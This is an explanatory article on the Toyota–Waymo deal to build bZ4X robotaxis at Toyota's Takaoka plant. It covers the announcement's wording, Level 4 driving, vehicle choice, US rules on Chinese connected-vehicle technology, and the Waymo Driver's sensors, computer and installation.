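# The Toyota and Waymo bZ4X robotaxi: from a Japanese car plant to driverless taxi service

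## What Toyota and Waymo announced, and what they left open

On 30 October 2026, the Japanese carmaker Toyota and the American self-driving company Waymo announced that Toyota will build driverless taxis for Waymo. The car is the bZ4X, a battery-electric crossover that Toyota already sells to private buyers, under the name bZ in North America. Toyota will assemble the cars and install Waymo's driving hardware at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City, Aichi Prefecture. According to Toyota (2026), the cars are due to start running in Japan in 2027. The United Kingdom and other markets where Waymo operates are due to follow in later years, but Toyota gave no dates for them.

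Toyota and Waymo made the announcement jointly, with statements by Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, and Hiroki Nakajima, executive vice president of Toyota. The companies said little about the vehicle beyond its rear legroom, automatic doors, powered tailgate and ambient lighting. Pappas (2026), in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*, identified it as the facelifted Japanese-market bZ4X with Waymo's sensors added around the body, and noted that Toyota gave no specifications for the taxi version.

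Waymo began in 2009 as Google's Self-Driving Car Project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It develops a driving system for other companies' cars and runs a service that lets passengers use an app to hail a car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported in *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, published in September 2026, that it was providing more than half a million trips a week in 15 US cities. When it first announced talks with Toyota in April 2025, it was providing about half as many trips a week in four metropolitan areas.

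Toyota has long said its goal is zero traffic accidents. Transport Topics wrote in *Toyota Starts Collaboration on Autonomous Cars With Waymo* that the company tends to be very cautious about introducing new car technology because it has a reputation for safety to protect.

Toyota (2025) called Woven by Toyota, the group's software arm, the "strategic enabler" of the proposed work with Waymo. Woven has a more modest role in the October 2026 announcement. It will study with both companies how data from Waymo's operations might improve safety for other road users. Neither Toyota nor Waymo gave it a stated task in building or running the taxi.

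### Robotaxis, Level 4 and the operating domain

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. A self-driving car is not yet a robotaxi if it has a trained employee behind the wheel, or if it drives around a city empty to gather test results.

Level 4 is a grade on the driving automation scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a human could. At Level 4 the system does all the driving under set conditions and needs no human to take over. If something goes wrong, a Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop, while a Level 3 car may hand control back to a person, who has to be ready for it. Toyota gives a shorter, equivalent definition in a footnote to the Japanese text of the announcement, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大*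 (2026).

Those set conditions make up the operating domain, which is the area, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a Level 4 system may drive. In Las Vegas, for example, Waymo (2026) opened rides at Harry Reid International Airport on 21 October 2026, when its service area in the city measured 24 square miles. A passenger who lands there can take a Waymo to a hotel inside that area, because the whole trip lies within the operating domain. The car might well be able to drive to Hoover Dam, some 30 miles away, but the passenger would need other transport because Waymo has not opened that road to its driverless service.

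Operating domains can also change. In the last week of October 2026, Waymo extended its Los Angeles service area to include Torrance, on the coast to the south, which had been outside its domain. A car can be Level 4 whether it serves a few streets in fine weather or most of a large city at all hours, because the grade depends on who does the driving and not on how much driving there is. Toyota and Waymo have not yet published a domain for the bZ4X in Japan.

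The Waymo Driver is Waymo's complete driving system of sensors, computer and software, which goes into cars that other companies make. Waymo designs it to work across different vehicles, so a carmaker such as Toyota can supply the car without supplying the driving system. At a press event in Tokyo in March 2026, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said that the company's main business is the Waymo Driver and that it does not aim to manufacture cars, according to The Road to Autonomy's *Will Tokyo Be Waymo's First Toyota Market?* (2026).

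### What became of the April 2025 agreement

The October announcement builds on a preliminary agreement the companies announced on 30 April 2025. They committed then only to "explore a collaboration" and said its scope would keep evolving. Toyota said the companies aimed to combine their strengths to develop "a new autonomous vehicle platform" and to look for ways to use Waymo's technology and Toyota's knowledge of vehicles in privately owned cars.

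A Waymo spokesperson was more definite on the same day, saying that Toyota would build the platform and Waymo would deploy it in its own fleet, according to Reuters' *Toyota, Waymo explore collaboration to speed up self-driving tech* (2025). The companies disclosed no terms, and Transport Topics reported that both said they were still working out how the collaboration might lead to products. Little had changed publicly eleven months later. On 27 March 2026, Panigrahi told reporters in Tokyo that Waymo planned to collaborate with Toyota and that the two were "exploring together" what they could do, The Road to Autonomy reported.

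The October announcement takes up the aim of a vehicle for Waymo's fleet. It gives a model, a factory and a starting year, none of which was public in March. It no longer uses the phrase "new autonomous vehicle platform", and the bZ4X is a model already on sale, which Toyota will adapt. The simplest reading is that the adapted bZ4X is that platform. But the companies may still have a purpose-built vehicle in mind for later and see the bZ4X as a first step. They have not said publicly which it is.

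The companies' plans for privately owned cars are no more definite than they were in April 2025, and may be slightly less so. That month, they announced that Waymo "will now begin to incorporate aspects of its technology" for such cars. In October 2026 Toyota wrote only that the two would "continue to explore the future of autonomous driving technology" for them, and gave no model, feature or date. It also did not specify that the technology would be Waymo's. Pappas wrote that the companies are actively researching how to put Waymo's system into private Toyotas, which is slightly more than they committed to. Toyota is also developing its own self-driving system, which it plans to build into passenger cars from 2028.

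### Testing, operation or launch in 2027

The companies described the start in 2027 in several ways, and the differences are large enough to change what a reader should expect.

In the body of the English announcement, Toyota promised "initial operations to test and validate an autonomous Toyota bZ4X fleet" but did not mention passengers in 2027. The subheading above it makes a stronger claim, that the companies will "begin scaling" the fleet that year. Scaling normally means adding cars to something that already works, so the term doesn't fit well with a first round of tests.

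The subheading of the Japanese version is plainer and could easily mislead. In it, Toyota wrote that operation of the bZ4X for Waymo's self-driving taxis begins in Japan in 2027. The Japanese word for operation, *unkō*, is also the everyday word for running a bus or train service, so a reader might reasonably picture taxis carrying passengers. In the body text, Toyota refers to initial operation "including" testing and validation. The word "including" allows for more than tests, perhaps rides for the public, but Toyota doesn't promise any.

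News reports emphasised different parts of the announcement. Jiji Press (2026), in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan*, wrote that Toyota would launch the country's first driverless taxis in 2027. News On Japan, summarising a television report in *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, likewise wrote that a "service" would begin that year. Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, focused on testing.

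Several steps separate a test from a taxi service. A company usually begins with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who watches the system and can take over. Waymo has been doing this in Tokyo, where crew members from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu supervise its cars. A company must then show that the vehicle and its software are ready to drive without that person, which is called validation, and get permission from the authorities. After that it can remove the safety driver, but it may still run the cars empty or with its own employees for a while before it admits the public and, as a further step, charges fares. A bZ4X could spend all of 2027 on Japanese roads with a safety driver every day and never earn a fare, which would fully meet the English promise but look like a failure to anyone who had relied on the Jiji report.

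The English wording deserves the most weight because it is the companies' own and the most specific about what the operations are for. On that reading, the companies have committed to testing the bZ4X in 2027 and might also carry paying passengers in it that year. Part of the confusion probably comes from Waymo's separate plan to carry its first public riders in Tokyo in 2027 if the authorities approve. Waymo announced that plan six weeks before the announcement with Toyota and did not mention the bZ4X. Waymo could therefore open a driverless taxi service to the public in Japan in 2027 using other cars, while the Toyotas are still in testing.

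### "First", "2027" and "20x"

The companies' claim to be first is also narrower than Jiji's, which describes the first driverless taxis in Japan without qualification. In the companies' English subheading, the cars are "paving the way" for the country's first "domestically manufactured" driverless ride-hailing service. In the body, Toyota added that the vehicles are "high-volume", meaning that the bZ4X is a mass-produced model rather than a small series built for the purpose. The companies therefore claim only a first among services that use mass-produced cars built in Japan. The claim would still be true if another operator, or Waymo itself, carried passengers earlier in imported cars.

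The Japanese and English versions also differ on whether this service already exists. In Japanese, Toyota called the project a big step towards *realising* Japan's first such service, while in English it is a milestone in the *expansion* of one. At the end of October 2026, there was no service to expand yet, as Waymo was still testing in Tokyo under supervision. The English may be a loose translation, or the writer may have meant that the Toyotas would join Waymo's planned Tokyo service once it was running. The second explanation fits the rest of the evidence rather well, but the companies have not confirmed it.

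Both language versions of Toyota's announcement give 2027 as the year the cars start running in Japan. Neither names a model year, although some accounts call the car a "2027 bZ4X". That label is also odd because model years are mainly used in North America, where the car is no longer called the bZ4X. Pappas's description, a facelifted Japanese-market bZ4X, is the safest. It is unknown whether Toyota will change the car again before production of the taxi version begins.

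Dolgov said that where Waymo operates, it is "up to 20x safer than human drivers" for serious crash injuries. The figure comes from an analysis that Waymo published in September 2026, covering 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Waymo's cars had a rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse that was 95% lower than that of human drivers on comparable roads, or one twentieth of the human rate. The "up to" matters because for all crashes with an injury, the reduction was 82%, or a factor of between five and six. None of those miles were driven in Japan or in the bZ4X, so the figure is not a forecast about Japan.

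### What the companies did not disclose

For a plan that involves a factory and at least two countries, the announcement contains remarkably few numbers. The main gaps are these:

- The companies gave no fleet size. "High-volume" describes the ordinary bZ4X and has no bearing on how many taxis Waymo has ordered. The only nearby figure, around 100 vehicles, belongs to Waymo's plan for Tokyo, which names no model.

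- They gave no price, either for a finished car or for the deal as a whole. Nor did they explain how they divide the cost of adapting the car and the plant.

- They named no service area. News On Japan reported that the companies had yet to decide where the vehicles would operate, and would consider the areas and operating conditions in the coming months. Tokyo is the obvious candidate, since Waymo already tests there, but neither company has tied the bZ4X to a city.

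- They set no date for the first paying riders in a bZ4X, in Japan or anywhere else. For the United Kingdom there is not even a year for the first car.

- They did not state who will own the cars. In both languages the ride-hailing service is Waymo's, although Jiji and News On Japan wrote as if Toyota would be launching it. Waymo could buy the cars outright, lease them, or leave ownership to a local taxi company. Jiji Press wrote that Toyota plans to "market" the vehicles in Britain, which hints at a sale, but a single verb in a short news item is thin evidence for who holds the title to a fleet.

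## Choosing the car: why Waymo added a Toyota to its fleet

Waymo does not make cars, so it needs a base vehicle, a carmaker's model to which it can add the Waymo Driver. The bZ4X will be the fourth in its current line-up, after the Jaguar I-PACE, the Hyundai IONIQ 5 and the Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese brand Zeekr. Waymo has used Toyota vehicles before. Its first test cars, when it was a Google project, were converted Priuses, and it later used SUVs from Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand.

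A robotaxi operator needs more from a car than a private buyer does. Its cars run for most of the day, carry passengers who may not shut the door, and have no driver to take over if the brakes fail. Waymo came closest to publishing a list of its requirements in October 2024, when it announced its deal with Hyundai. It praised the IONIQ 5 for long driving shifts on a single charge, fast charging, legroom, headroom and cargo space, and said Hyundai would deliver the cars with redundant hardware and powered doors. A car for Japan and Britain must also suit driving on the left and meet local laws, and it should stay in production long enough to justify the work of adapting it.

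### How the bZ4X measures up

Toyota has given no range for the taxi. The cars it sells to the public are the best guide, but their range depends heavily on the test used. When Toyota (2026) launched the bZ4X Touring in Japan in February, it quoted a battery of 74.69 kWh and a range of 734 km for the front-wheel-drive model under the Japanese test. The Touring is a longer version that Subaru builds at its Yajima plant, so it is not the car Toyota will convert at Takaoka. For the standard model, which has a battery of almost the same size, Pappas gave a range of up to 505 km under the European test and 406 km under the American one.

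Even the lowest of those figures may be enough for a day's service. Waymo's commercial fleet passed 4,000 cars on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026). Half a million trips a week across 4,000 cars is about 18 trips per car per day. If each trip is 8 km long and the car drives another 4 km empty to reach the next passenger (both numbers are guesses), it covers about 215 km a day and uses roughly 40 kWh, going by the American test. The sensors and computer also need power, even when the car is standing still, and each kilowatt they draw over a 20-hour day adds another 20 kWh. On these assumptions, the bZ4X can run all day on one charge if the driving system draws 1 kW, but not if it draws 2 kW. The companies have not said how much it will draw.

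Toyota says the bZ4X Touring charges from about 10% to 80% in about 28 minutes on a 150 kW charger, even at −10°C, if the car has warmed its battery beforehand. The IONIQ 5 has an 800-volt system and is probably faster on a charger powerful enough to use it. But most of the rapid chargers in Toyota's Japanese network are in the 150 kW class, where the difference would be smaller. A taxi can also charge at night, when demand is low, so a half-hour charge is unlikely to rule out the bZ4X.

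Of the passenger features Toyota named, the automatic doors matter most to the operator. A human taxi driver can close a door that a passenger leaves open, but a driverless car without automatic doors has to wait for someone to close it. Passengers in Japan will also expect them, because taxi drivers there have long opened and closed the rear door from their own seat. The power liftgate should help in the same way when passengers load or unload luggage.

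Toyota gave no figure for legroom, but in the Touring, the longer version of the bZ4X, the front and rear passengers' hips are 1,000 mm apart, and rear passengers have 113 mm of clearance above their heads. Toyota lists the Touring's luggage space as 619 litres, about 1.4 times that of the ordinary bZ4X, which implies roughly 440 litres for the shorter car. That should hold a couple of large suitcases but might not fit a family's luggage for a trip to the airport.

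The Ojai is a better taxi in this respect because it has a low, flat floor and wide sliding doors on both sides, as 凤凰网's *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶* (2026) describes. According to Pappas, Toyota kept the standard bodywork apart from the sensors, so the bZ4X's doors presumably still swing outwards. Such doors take up room on a narrow Tokyo street and can endanger passing cyclists. Toyota promised "greater accessibility" but did not mention a ramp or a wheelchair space.

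A computer must also be able to steer and brake the car. The production car already allows this to some extent, as the Touring has a system that slows and steers gently for bends, and a remote-control parking function. These aids rely on a person to step in if a part breaks. A Level 4 car has no such person, so it needs redundancy, meaning backup braking, steering, power or computing that takes over if the main part fails. Waymo mentioned redundant hardware in its announcement with Hyundai, but neither Waymo nor Toyota mentioned any for the bZ4X. Toyota is presumably adding it, since the car could hardly do the job without it, but which parts it will duplicate is unknown.

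The bZ4X does well on the remaining points. Toyota still makes it, gave it a facelift in 2025 and added the Touring in 2026, which suggests that it will stay on sale for some years, although Toyota has not said how long. Toyota already sells a right-hand-drive version in Japan and Britain, which matters even for a driverless taxi because safety drivers have to use the wheel during tests and need a clear view of oncoming traffic. The ordinary bZ4X is already legal to sell in Japan, Britain and the United States, although the taxi's extra equipment may need fresh approval and driving without a human requires separate permission.

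### The fleet it would join

The I-PACE still makes up most of Waymo's fleet. When Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced their partnership in 2018, they spoke of up to 20,000 cars. Magna, a contract manufacturer, built the model in Austria until production ended in 2024 (George, 2025, *Toyota And Google's Waymo May Build An Autonomous Car Platform Together*). In August 2026, 凤凰网 put the number of I-PACEs in the fleet at about 3,700. That is close to the 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the version on the Jaguars, that Waymo recalled in June (王, 2026, *加州对L4自动驾驶公司下禁令，给中国企业提醒了什么？*). Waymo never came near 20,000, so large numbers in a partnership announcement are a poor guide to how many cars will reach the road.

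The Ojai is its successor in the United States. Zeekr, which belongs to the Geely group, builds the van in China, and Waymo adds its driving system in Arizona. Waymo had imported more than 3,200 since 2024, including over 2,600 in 2026, according to Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing Forbes. Axios reported that the research firm MoffettNathanson expected the imports to reach 5,000 by the end of the year.

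Far fewer were carrying paying passengers. Waymo opened the Ojai to the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in August and had about 300 in commercial service that month, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Adding the Jaguars gives about 4,000 cars, which agrees well with Axios's figure. The number has probably grown since. Denver and San Diego joined in September, and in October Waymo announced a silver version with new seats, carpets and a wireless phone charger.

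Hyundai builds the IONIQ 5 for Waymo at its plant in the US state of Georgia. The companies promised a "significant volume" over several years but gave no figure. *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership* (Herger, 2026) lists the IONIQ 5 among the vehicles that Waymo currently uses. Axios reported in September that the car was still in testing, so its inclusion in that list doesn't mean that passengers can hail one.

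| Vehicle | Maker | Country of assembly | Volume | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-PACE | Jaguar Land Rover | Austria | Up to 20,000 announced; about 3,700 in the fleet in August 2026 | In paid service; production ended in 2024 |
| Ojai | Zeekr (Geely) | China | More than 3,200 imported by August 2026; 5,000 expected by the end of the year | In paid service and expanding |
| IONIQ 5 | Hyundai | United States | "Significant volume"; no figure | In testing as of September |
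| bZ4X | Toyota | Japan | No figure | Announced; first operations due in 2027 |

### The US rule on Chinese technology in cars

The Ojai's Chinese origin is a political problem for Waymo. Since March 2025, the US Commerce Department has had a rule on connected vehicles, which exchange data with the outside world by radio, as nearly all new cars do. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited national security, saying China or Russia could force companies under their control to hand over data or allow remote access to cars in the United States. The rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, including ordinary cars and the Ojai.

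In its guidance, BIS lists three bans:

- From model year 2027, companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia may not sell certain connected vehicles in the United States, even if they are based elsewhere.

- Also from model year 2027, nobody may import for sale or sell a connected vehicle containing connectivity or automated-driving software from such companies.

- From model year 2030, nobody may import their connectivity hardware. For parts that have no model year the date is 1 January 2029.

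A model year usually begins in the calendar year before it, so the first two bans already affect new cars. The hardware ban leaves more time. The regulation, as published in the US government's online code, the eCFR, exempts connectivity hardware that arrives inside a car from a model year before 2030.

The Ojai may fall outside the first ban, even though a Chinese-owned company makes it. Waymo says that Zeekr supplies only a basic vehicle, and that Waymo installs its own driving and connectivity technology in Arizona. The wording of the rule gives this some support. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*, the ban on Chinese-controlled makers concerns finished connected vehicles that contain connectivity hardware or the software in question, so it arguably doesn't cover a van that arrives with neither.

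At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, suggested that Waymo was using a "backdoor" around the rule, Carscoops reported. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the Zeekr vans have "no connectivity" and that all the autonomous systems are installed in the United States. Waymo could be complying with the rule and still be doing something the rule's supporters had hoped to prevent.

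Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, have proposed a law that would go further. Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026) compares the rule with their bill, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, as introduced in April. The rule is based mainly on who controls the company behind the technology, while the bill is also based on where the car comes from. From 1 January 2027, it would ban the import, manufacture or sale of any connected vehicle that comes from China or was designed there. It would also ban vehicles from any manufacturer in which Chinese entities own more than 15%. The penalty for each violation would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

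Waymo would find it hard to make the Ojai comply with those terms. It might argue that the van is not a connected vehicle on arrival, or that the finished taxi comes from Arizona, but Zeekr's ownership would remain a problem. From 2030 at the earliest, the bill would also extend the hardware ban to battery electronics, airbags and seatbelts, which are much harder to replace than a modem. The list of banned acts does not expressly include running a car already in the country, so the law would probably stop new Ojais before it removed existing ones.

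The bill was not yet law when Axios wrote about it in September. A Senate committee had approved it unanimously in July (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026, *Slotkin, Moreno Bill to Protect National & Economic Security from Chinese Vehicles*), but the full Senate and the House still had to act, and Congress may change the terms. Waymo told Axios that it supported the bill's broader aims and intended to comply.

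Waymo may have turned to Toyota because of the rule. The two companies announced their first agreement six weeks after it took effect, but neither has linked the agreement to the rule, so the connection is an inference. I would consider it weak on the timing alone, but Toyota also said in the announcement that the car would go to "other Waymo-serviced markets", and the cities where Waymo carried passengers in late 2026 were all American.

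However, the companies plan to start in Japan and Britain, where the American rule does not apply. Axios named the Hyundai IONIQ 5 as the likely replacement if Washington blocks the Ojai, and suggested that Waymo could send later Zeekr vans overseas. Pappas left open whether the Toyota will reach American cities. It could be a backup there, but Waymo would have to import it, whereas Hyundai builds the IONIQ 5 in Georgia.

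### Several carmakers or one

Waymo had decided to use several carmakers before it had a firm plan with Toyota. In April 2025 its spokesperson Chris Bonelli told George that the company was building an industry "which includes multiple vehicle manufacturing partners", and that the Hyundai and Zeekr plans were still in place.

The I-PACE shows why relying on a single supplier is risky. Jaguar ended production for its own reasons, and a robotaxi company that depended on that model alone would have had to stop growing once it ran out of cars. The Ojai carries a different risk, since an act of Congress could cut off the supply. With three models, Waymo can keep expanding even if it has trouble getting one of them.

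However, a vehicle shortage does not explain the Toyota deal very well. In August Waymo had imported more than ten times as many Ojais as it had in commercial service, and 凤凰网 reported that nearly 1,000 were waiting at the Arizona plant. Finishing and deploying those vans was more urgent than adding another carmaker.

Having more suppliers should also help Waymo negotiate prices, but only if it can move an order from one to another. A left-hand-drive IONIQ 5 from Georgia gives it little leverage over Toyota when negotiating for taxis in Tokyo. Market access is a better argument for adding a Toyota, because a car that Toyota builds in Japan for Japanese roads comes with local dealers, mechanics and parts, and Japanese officials know the company well.

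Each extra model adds work. Engineers must find places for the sensors, connect the computer to different brakes and steering, and design new backups. Waymo must then validate the car and software together, because a car's weight, height and braking affect how the same software performs. Depots must also stock separate bumpers, doors and windscreens, and mechanics need training on the new model.

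Much of this work costs about the same for a hundred cars as for several thousand. If adapting a model cost a hypothetical $50 million, it would add $500,000 per car in a fleet of 100 but $10,000 per car in a fleet of 5,000. Waymo's Tokyo plan involves around 100 vehicles, which could hardly justify a new model by themselves, so the companies are probably planning for a much larger fleet.

Waymo has two ways to keep the cost down. It designed its modular sixth-generation system to move between vehicles with less rework. It can also use a single model in a city, so that a depot there needs only one set of parts. Denver and San Diego opened to the public in September with only Ojais, while Tampa opened with Jaguars, according to Axios. A Japanese fleet made up entirely of bZ4Xs would follow the same pattern.

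### Why Toyota in particular

Dolgov said Waymo chose Toyota out of respect for the "legendary safety, reliability, and quality" of its vehicles, and mentioned Japan as a key international market. Reliability matters a great deal for a car that works most of the day, because a taxi earns nothing while it is being repaired. But companies tend to praise their partners. In 2024 Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called Hyundai a great partner for its focus on sustainability and its plans for electric vehicles. Neither statement explains why the other carmaker would not have been suitable.

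The Road to Autonomy, an industry newsletter, made a more specific case months before the October announcement. It argued that Toyota could align hardware and software closely at high volume, export the result, and had the production capacity to support Waymo's expansion around the world. It also said that Toyota, as a respected domestic company, might help with Japanese regulators and public acceptance. It added that a later move into privately owned cars could put the two companies in direct competition with Tesla.

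The announcement has since supported the first point, because Toyota will assemble the car and install the driving hardware in the same plant. The second is plausible, but the newsletter only said that Toyota "could potentially" help, and no Japanese authority has indicated that a domestic car will have an easier time. Toyota has the capacity for the third, but whether Waymo gets much of it depends on the size of its order.

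## Building the car: fitting the Waymo Driver at the Takaoka plant

To turn an ordinary bZ4X into a robotaxi, Toyota has to add sensors around the body, a computer, wiring and cooling for them, and backups for the steering and brakes. Toyota calls the equipment "Waymo's AV hardware" (AV stands for autonomous vehicle) and has not published a parts list. The best guide to it is the sixth-generation Waymo Driver, which Waymo already runs on the Ojai and is adapting to the IONIQ 5.

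### The sensors

When Waymo (2024) introduced the sixth-generation Driver, it listed 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and an unspecified number of microphones. The sensors' fields of view overlap on all sides of the car and reach up to 500 metres. The fifth generation, on the Jaguars, has 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo has cut the total number of sensors by 42%, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*.

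Cameras are the only sensors on the car that can tell a red light from a green one. Waymo (2026) built the new system around a 17-megapixel camera, and says it needs fewer cameras than it would at 5 or 8 megapixels. The cameras can pick out detail in deep shadow even when headlights shine straight at them. But they need some light, they don't measure distance directly, and rain, dirt or ice on the lens can block their view.

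Lidar makes up for much of this. It sends out laser beams and uses the reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, so it works in complete darkness. Waymo points short-range lidars at the same areas as the cameras so that the software can accurately measure the distance to each object in the image. A few centimetres can matter when someone opens the door of a parked car or a cyclist squeezes past. Spray from other vehicles and highly reflective signs can distort the lidar's picture. Waymo says it has redesigned the lidar to cope better with both.

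Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, speed and approximate size. It works in any light and is the sensor least affected by rain and snow, but its picture is coarser than a lidar's and it can't read signs. The microphones sit around the roof dome and pick up the sounds of sirens and railway crossings. Waymo says they can often detect a siren, and which way it is moving, before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

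Suppose a cyclist without lights rides out from behind a parked van on a wet night. The cameras may record only a dark smudge, but the radar detects movement and measures its speed, and the lidar gives the cyclist's outline and distance. The software can combine these readings and brake, even though the camera image alone might not have been enough.

Tesla relies on cameras alone, so it has fewer parts to buy and fit. At a conference in August 2025, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, defended using lidar and radar as well, calling them "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025). If the bZ4X carries Waymo's standard set, the Takaoka plant will have to mount, wire and align at least 23 sensors on every car.

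It may also mean building more than one version of the car. A robotaxi can spend all day on the street with nobody to wipe its sensors, so Waymo builds in cleaning systems and adapts them to the climate. If Waymo ever ran in snowy Sapporo, a bZ4X there might need different cleaning equipment from one in Tokyo.

Pappas noted that Toyota's pictures show sensors on the roof, front bumper, front wings, rear bumper, tailgate and rear spoiler, but he did not say which type of sensor is in each place. The low ones probably cover the area close to the car, as they did on the fifth-generation system. On that system, lidars around the edge of the car detected obstacles directly in front of it, and cameras beside the lidars helped the software identify them (Waymo, 2020).

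Sensors on the bumpers and tailgate could be awkward in daily use. Even light damage to a bumper in a minor collision may put a sensor out of alignment. The tailgate moves every time a passenger loads a suitcase, and any sensor on it has to return to almost exactly the same position when it closes.

### The computer and the backups

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (August 2026) describes the computer that turns the sensor data into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. The computer does all its driving calculations on board within milliseconds, so the car doesn't have to wait for an answer over a mobile network.

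The main news that month was a custom chip that Waymo designed to process raw data from the cameras, lidars and radars. It removes noise from night-time images, for instance, and combines what the sensors detect before passing the result to the main driving software. The computer contains two of these chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026), and Waymo says they perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second.

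Waymo's custom chip supplements other companies' processors rather than replacing them, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*. AMD, NVIDIA, Samsung and TSMC are among the partners Waymo named. A shortage at one of them could delay taxis at Takaoka even if Toyota had every part of the ordinary car in stock.

Waymo compares the two halves of the computer to independent engines. They normally share the work, and if one fails, the other takes over. The computer has two custom chips, which suggests one in each half, although Waymo has not confirmed that. It also hasn't said whether one half can finish a trip or only bring the car to a safe stop. Either would meet the definition of Level 4, but a car that stopped in the road at every computer fault would not work well as a taxi.

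The computer has to fit in the boot and run off the car's battery, as Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) pointed out. It also shares the car's liquid cooling, so Toyota has to run coolant to it and make sure the cooling system can handle the extra heat. The computer's power consumption, which Waymo has not published, will affect whether a bZ4X can get through a day without recharging.

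A backup computer helps only if the car can carry out its commands. The trade publication Automotive Dive lists backup steering and braking among the safeguards of the sixth-generation Waymo Driver. These are as much a part of the car as of the driving system, so Toyota would be the natural company to add them, as Hyundai does for the IONIQ 5. The backups also need their own power supply, because if the main and backup steering shared a fuse, one fault could disable both.

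### Which generation the bZ4X will carry

Neither Toyota nor Waymo has said which generation of the Waymo Driver the bZ4X will carry. The sixth is the most likely, because it was still Waymo's latest in August 2026 and was designed to fit different vehicles. Waymo unveiled it in August 2024 and began driverless operation with it 18 months later, in February 2026. A seventh generation would have to go from unveiling to service considerably faster to carry passengers in Japan in 2027, although Waymo could begin testing one with safety drivers.

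The car could also use a revised sixth generation of the Driver, since Waymo says it is developing more custom components. Even if it uses the present version, it may not have exactly that version's 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, because Waymo rearranges the sensors for each vehicle. Toyota's pictures show where the sensors are but not the computer inside, so they don't establish which version the car uses.

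### From assembled car to working taxi

Toyota has announced only two stages for Takaoka: assembling the base vehicle and installing Waymo's hardware. The rest of the sequence described here is based on Waymo's other vehicles and on the plant it runs with Magna in Mesa, Arizona.

| Step | What Toyota has announced for Takaoka | What Waymo does elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare wiring, power and mounts | Nothing specific | Works with carmakers so that cars arrive ready for the hardware |
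| Fit sensors and computer | Will take place there | Builds up the components at Mesa, then installs them in the car |
| Calibrate the sensors | Nothing | Has not described it for Mesa |
| Check the finished car | Nothing | Runs hardware and software checks and a drive with a person at the wheel |
| Release it to the fleet | Nothing | Sends Phoenix cars straight into service and ships others to local depots |

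A car factory's biggest advantage is in preparing the car. Cables have to run from every corner of the car to the computer, and the sensors need rigid mounts. In a finished car, a technician may have to remove bumpers and interior panels to reach the right places, then put them back. Assembly line workers can lay the same cables before the panels go on. Waymo already gets part of this benefit at Mesa by agreeing with carmakers on what they will prepare in advance.

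Waymo's Chris Bonelli told Automotive Dive that workers at Mesa first assemble the Waymo Driver's components and then integrate them into the cars. That order makes sense because a bad connection in a roof unit is much easier to find on a workbench than after the unit is bolted to a car. For Takaoka, Waymo could ship complete units for Toyota to install, or Toyota could assemble some of them itself. Waymo builds core lidar components in California, so it will probably ship at least some parts to Japan.

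The sensors then need calibration. The computer can combine their measurements accurately only if it has the exact position and direction of each sensor. A common method is to park the car among targets at known positions, compare those positions with each sensor's measurements, and store a correction for each sensor. An uncorrected error of 0.1 degrees in a sensor's direction makes an object 10 metres away appear less than 2 cm out of place, but an object 500 metres away appear 87 cm out of place. At half a degree, the error at 500 metres is over four metres, which could put a stationary lorry in the wrong lane.

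After installation at Mesa, Waymo drives each car manually to test its hardware and software. This factory check shows only whether that car matches the design. Waymo validates the model's combination of car and software separately, once and again after major changes. A bZ4X with a loose cable could fail the factory check even if Waymo had already shown the model to be safe.

The last step is release, which Waymo calls commissioning. Waymo reported in *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) that cars for Phoenix could drive themselves out of the plant and pick up their first public passengers less than 30 minutes later, while cars for other cities could start service within hours of reaching their depot. The first Toyotas can't go straight into service, because Waymo still has to validate the bZ4X and get permission to run it driverless in Japan. They will presumably go to a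 test depot first.

### The two plants

Toyota opened the Takaoka plant in 1966 to build the Corolla and later also built the RAV4 there. In its announcement with Waymo, Toyota did not give the plant's output or say how much of that output the taxis would take up.

It is unclear whether Takaoka builds the ordinary bZ4X. ClubAlfa's *Toyota’s robotaxi gamble* places production for global markets at Motomachi, another Toyota plant in the same city. This is weak evidence, and Toyota may have since moved the model or added a second line. But if ClubAlfa is right, workers at Takaoka would have to learn to build the base car as well as fit the driving system, and the taxi would benefit less from Toyota's experience with the standard model.

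The Mesa plant is newer but better documented. When Waymo announced it in May 2025, the company had received its last Jaguar I-PACE and had just over 1,500 cars in service. It planned to fit out more than 2,000 further I-PACEs at Mesa by the end of 2026. Magna, Waymo's contract manufacturer, leases the building, which covers 239,000 square feet (about 22,000 square metres).

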